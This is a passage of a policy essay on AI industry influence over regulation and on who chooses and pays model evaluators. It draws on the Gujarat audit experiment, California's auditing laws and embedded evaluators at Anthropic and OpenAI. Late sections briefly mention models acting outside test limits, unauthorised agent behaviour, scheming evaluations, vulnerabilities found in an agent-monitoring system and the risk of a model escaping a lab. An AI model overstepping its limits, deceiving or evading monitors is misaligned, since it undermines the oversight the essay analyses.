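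The timing suggests that his call mattered, because the White House was still expecting a ceremony that morning, though Trump might have balked anyway. There is stronger evidence that objections from AI companies and Sacks led to the shorter review. They had complained that 90 days was too burdensome, the administration changed that part and little else, and Trump approved the result when he thought the industry would accept it.

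The cancellation therefore falls short of the standard, mainly because it did not last. The cut from 90 days to 30 comes closer, since industry pressure probably caused it, but whether it harmed the public is still unknown. If it did, it was what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture, because a review survived. Even these conclusions depend heavily on accounts from unnamed officials, some of whom had just lost an argument with Sacks and may have exaggerated his role.

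### Other decisions in America and Europe

The American government has taken other steps that suited AI companies. The Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported. The White House also sent a letter opposing HB 286, an AI bill in Utah. Republicans control Utah's government, so party rivalry does not explain the letter. In September 2026 the administration chose a voluntary accord with leading companies over binding rules. A company can leave a voluntary accord when it becomes inconvenient, which is likely to be when the accord matters most.

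The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a draft order that would have created a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. This body could have imposed common standards or let the largest developers write their own rules. Without knowing its powers and who would have run it, it is impossible to say whether the industry won or the public lost anything when the draft stalled.

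European officials have also made concessions. The digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, delayed duties on high-risk uses of AI. Birhane and colleagues criticise the European Commission for adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the Act had fully taken effect. Companies also helped to write the code of practice for general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and others, who found that the code grew weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights became optional.

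As with audits, a delay can be reasonable while standards are unfinished, but granting another once they exist looks more like deference. However, the EU has had the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, so observers will soon be able to compare its actions with what the Act requires, as Carpenter recommends.

Other decisions suggest that governments do not generally defer to AI developers. The American government restricted Anthropic's Fable models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companies. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier developers. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract when officials began work on the vetting plan.

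A government can be severe with one company and still be lenient with the others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worried that the June order gave the director of the National Security Agency so much discretion that the government could use it against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. A regulator that punished a president's critics and spared his friends would be failing the public, but not deferring to the industry as a whole. The inquiry is also weak evidence until the Commission decides whether to act, because an agency can investigate a company for years without changing what the company does.

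### Lobbying and election money

The industry has far more lobbyists than its critics do. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Cheng and Tanglis, who found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of them. One of the experts said that industry also accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held that year. These figures measure only lobbying effort and access to officials.

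Companies may tell officials something different in these meetings from what they say publicly. Wei and colleagues cite news reports that many companies supported AI regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. OpenAI and Anthropic's public support for the vetting plan is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though unnamed people familiar with the discussions also said OpenAI supported the plan.

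Election spending has grown since those interviews. Birhane and colleagues report that Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Zuckerberg have since given political groups tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

The vetting plan shows how hard it is to connect such spending with a result. Brockman helped pay for a campaign against strict AI rules, yet his company supported the plan that Trump cancelled. Musk had spent more than anyone, but by his own account he spoke to Trump too late to affect the decision. His money may have bought him access more than any particular policy. He and Zuckerberg each spoke to the president around the time of the decision, which very few advocates of stricter rules could have done.

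Donors can also influence politicians without spending much. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator drops a bill for that reason, donors have no need to spend money against them, so the influence does not appear in spending records.

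Campaign spending is hard to interpret even when the targeted candidate loses. Suppose an industry group spends $10 million against a legislator who wrote a safety law, and the legislator loses by two percentage points. The money or local issues might have decided the result. Either way, other legislators may conclude that writing such laws is dangerous, and that effect could last much longer than the campaign. To measure it, researchers would need to compare similar legislators who were easier or harder for the group to target, and see how their treatment of AI bills changed after the election.

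### Ideology and competition with China

Trump may have cancelled the plan simply because he dislikes regulation. One person familiar with the decision told Axios that this was the main reason. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump repealed an order by President Biden that required developers of the most capable models to share their safety test results with the government.

This explanation fits well with what happened in May, when Trump rejected a voluntary plan that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. A president who deferred to the leading developers would have had little reason to reject it, but one who disliked regulation might have done so anyway. The explanation fits less well with June, when Trump accepted almost the same text. WIRED's account suggests that the industry's agreement to 30 days helped to persuade him, so industry support may have overcome his ideological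 objections.

The two explanations also overlap. An industry can help elect or appoint people who already share its views and who will then favour it without further pressure. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital and kept his influence after he left. Two months before he intervened, he had been one of the officials responsible for AI policy. This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described. It would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard only if the industry had worked to put such people in office for this purpose and the resulting policy had harmed the public.

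Both sides cited competition with China, so it does not explain why Trump preferred one position to the other. Sacks told Trump that long reviews would slow American companies and give China an advantage. Some officials replied that without a review, China could use newly released American models to attack the country's infrastructure. Bessent also wanted to discuss a similar system with the Chinese government, but those talks had to wait until the administration settled its own policy.

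He may have found the argument about speed more convincing because he had heard it more often. The experts told Wei and colleagues in early 2024 that companies regularly warned policymakers about losing an AI race to China. If years of such warnings shaped officials' thinking, their concern about China is partly a result of the industry's influence and is not a fully separate explanation. But officials also had their own reasons to worry about China, and the warnings could be true even if companies profited from them.

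One way to tell these motives apart is to look at cases where they conflict. An official who cares mainly about China should support rules that would keep models out of Chinese hands, such as strict security requirements, even if AI companies dislike them. An official who dislikes regulation should oppose even rules that the largest companies have requested. An official who defers to the industry should change position when the industry does.

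The new Congress will provide another test. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and many of them have criticised Trump as too lenient with AI companies. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". If Democratic committees also drop mandatory testing after companies object, Republican ideology will no longer be enough to explain the deference. If Congress passes a testing requirement and Trump vetoes it, his own beliefs will look more important, particularly if the largest developers had asked him to sign the bill.

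## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the tester

A developer that fails to stop a testing law can still try to influence the tests. If it chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to write a favourable report even when nobody asks for one, because it wants to be hired again. The tests could then reveal very little, even under a strict law.

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 on each evaluation and does three a year for one developer. If favourable reports would keep that client for five years, they are worth $3 million. Suppose also that the evaluator would lose $20 million of business if someone exposed a false report, but that the chance of exposure is only 5 per cent. A false report pays whenever

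G > p × L

where G is the profit from keeping the client, p the chance of exposure and L the loss that exposure would bring. Here G is $3 million and p × L is $1 million, so dishonesty pays. Rechecking enough reports to raise the chance of exposure to 20 per cent would raise the expected loss to $4 million, and honesty would pay. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer would also work, because it would reduce G to almost nothing.

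### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

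The system already had safeguards. For example, an auditor could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

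The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 as they were. The reform made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
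- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. When engineers checked, 59 per cent of readings exceeded the limit. In the table, a reading "just below" the limit is between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

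| Measure | Old system (per cent) | Reformed system (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73 | 39 |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19 | 14 |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29 | 5 |

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the reformed system than under the other one. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

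Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator was lenient about small breaches. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system enlarged the 0.21 estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when their readings are capped.

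Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported markedly more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers think the changes work best together, because a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no rechecks, and auditors could still win business by being known as lenient if they were not assigned at random. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

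### Which parts carry over to AI

An AI evaluator that wants more work from a developer has the same motive as Gujarat's auditors, and a legislature could easily copy the random assignment and fixed fees. Rechecking is harder to copy, because the engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors and compared the results with a fixed limit (150 milligrams per cubic metre for particles).

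Nobody has a comparable limit for how likely a model is to deceive its developer. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised many tests for such behaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. If two evaluators disagree about a model, one may be dishonest, or both may be honest and using different methods. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator could therefore encourage evaluators to adopt the same method, even a bad one.

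Other AI tests are easier to recheck than pollution measurements. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model. A second evaluator can run the same hacking challenges on that copy and should get a similar score.

AI also has far fewer companies, with about five large developers and a handful of evaluators. Even under random assignment, an evaluator that did a developer a favour would probably work with it again soon. A small group of well-known evaluators has more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues note that reputation has not kept audits reliable in the United States when regulators were not watching, even in very concentrated markets.

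Accurate reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. Making evaluations more honest would probably achieve less under a law like the Massachusetts proposal, which would not let the state halt a model because of what an evaluator found.

### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

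Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually pay a credit rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. A favourable rating lets them borrow more cheaply, and they can hire another agency if they dislike the rating they get.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies on whether who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. In one, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in method could explain a constant gap, but it does not easily explain one that grew with the business at stake. However, the study was not an experiment, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate.

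Griffin and Tang studied one credit rating agency's ratings of securities made from bundles of debt. The team that monitored these securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so the source of its income cannot by itself explain the difference. Each team's closeness to the client may have mattered more.

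In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which borrowers had to pay for ratings upfront. This made it harder for borrowers to withhold a fee because of a bad rating, but they still chose the agency. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor.

### California's two laws

The two AI auditing laws California enacted in September 2026 also leave that choice with the company. SB 813 lets state-designated verifiers accept market-rate payment from the developers they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. Verifiers must report to the state each year on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence. They may redact trade secrets but must describe what they removed and why. The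 law does not require anyone to publish an assessment's findings.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). So an auditor could go easy on a client in the hope of a job the following month, much as American patent examiners favoured firms that later hired them.

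### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Each company chooses its own evaluators. People quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October the companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

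Ten days later, Anthropic announced generous terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical risks, still needs permission to publish.

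METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic pays its other main evaluator, Faculty, which is owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that several evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture does not need Anthropic's fees to survive, but like the rating agency in Strobl and Xia's study, it has other business at stake.

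OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Another, Transluce, has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

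Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The month before, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

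Evaluators have still criticised the companies that admitted them. The nonprofit METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR its best access later that year. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. These cases show that evaluators chosen by a developer do not always write lenient reports. But METR takes no fees, so the cases are weak evidence of how a paid evaluator would behave.

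### Government institutes without a right of access

Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded but depends on developers for access to unreleased models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, although similar American organisations had received it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not left the institute out before. Later that month Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would give the institute new models.

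Anthropic's reason is unconfirmed. The institute had recently published a post about unauthorised behaviour by agents using Mythos 5, but no evidence links that post to the decision. American export restrictions could also explain it, since in June the government temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models. Whatever the reason, an institute that needs permission for its next test might hesitate to publish harsh criticism.

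| Arrangement | Who selects the tester | Who pays | What the tester sees | Who may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813 verifier | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | Whatever the two agree | Left to the two parties |
| AB 1405 auditor, from 2029 | Client, from a state register | Client | Whatever the two agree | The client receives the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Almost everything Anthropic's risk staff see | METR, after narrow redactions |
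| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Faculty, with tighter limits than METR |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing | Selected models and records | Assessors, after redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer decides whether to admit it | British government | Models the developer shares | The institute |

### Random assignment

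A state could assign evaluators to developers at random from an approved list. Developers could object that each new evaluator would have to learn how their systems work. If that cost $300,000 and the evaluator then did three evaluations a year at $1 million each, changing evaluators every year would add 10 per cent to the bill, and changing every three years about 3 per cent. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this reason.

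The secrecy objection is stronger, because a developer might have to admit people who also work for its rivals. Reuters reported that companies and evaluators had discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single client. METR has a better solution at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. A law could require such separation and let developers reject an evaluator with a specific conflict of interest.

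### A pool funded by a levy

Developers could instead pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. If five developers each needed three evaluations a year, and a second evaluator repeated a fifth of them, there would be 18 evaluations a year. At $1 million each, these would cost $18 million, or 0.012% of the developers' revenue if it totaled $150 billion a year.

If each developer paid a levy in proportion to its revenue, one earning $60 billion would pay $7.2 million and one earning $500 million would pay $60,000. The larger company could fairly complain that it was paying for its competitors' tests, but the levy would take only 0.012 per cent of its revenue. The smaller one would save almost all of the $3 million it would otherwise owe.

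Secrecy is a weak objection to a levy, since the people who run the fund need to see invoices, not models. Control of the fund is a more serious problem, because developers who could renegotiate the levy every year could threaten to cut it after a critical report. The law should therefore set the levy by formula. The Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves.

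### Testing by the government

A government laboratory would not need a developer's fees, but it would need expensive specialists and computing power, which a levy could fund. Without secure funding, the laboratory might have to hand the work back to the industry, as the FAA did when it let Boeing's employees certify much of the 737 MAX. Public inspectors can also fail for other reasons. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the pollution limits.

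Developers worry that officials could leak their secrets, and a model might also escape from a badly secured laboratory. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted outside the intended limits of tests at two of its external partners. Officials could reduce both risks by running their tests on the developer's own computers, though the developer might then see the questions and train its next model to pass. Google DeepMind has taken part in a pilot that hides the evaluator's prompts from Google, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the prompts would be especially useful for government tests, which may contain classified information about weapons or hacking.

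A government laboratory would also need a legal right to test models before release. Britain's institute has public money and experienced staff, but it still did not get access to Mythos 5.1.
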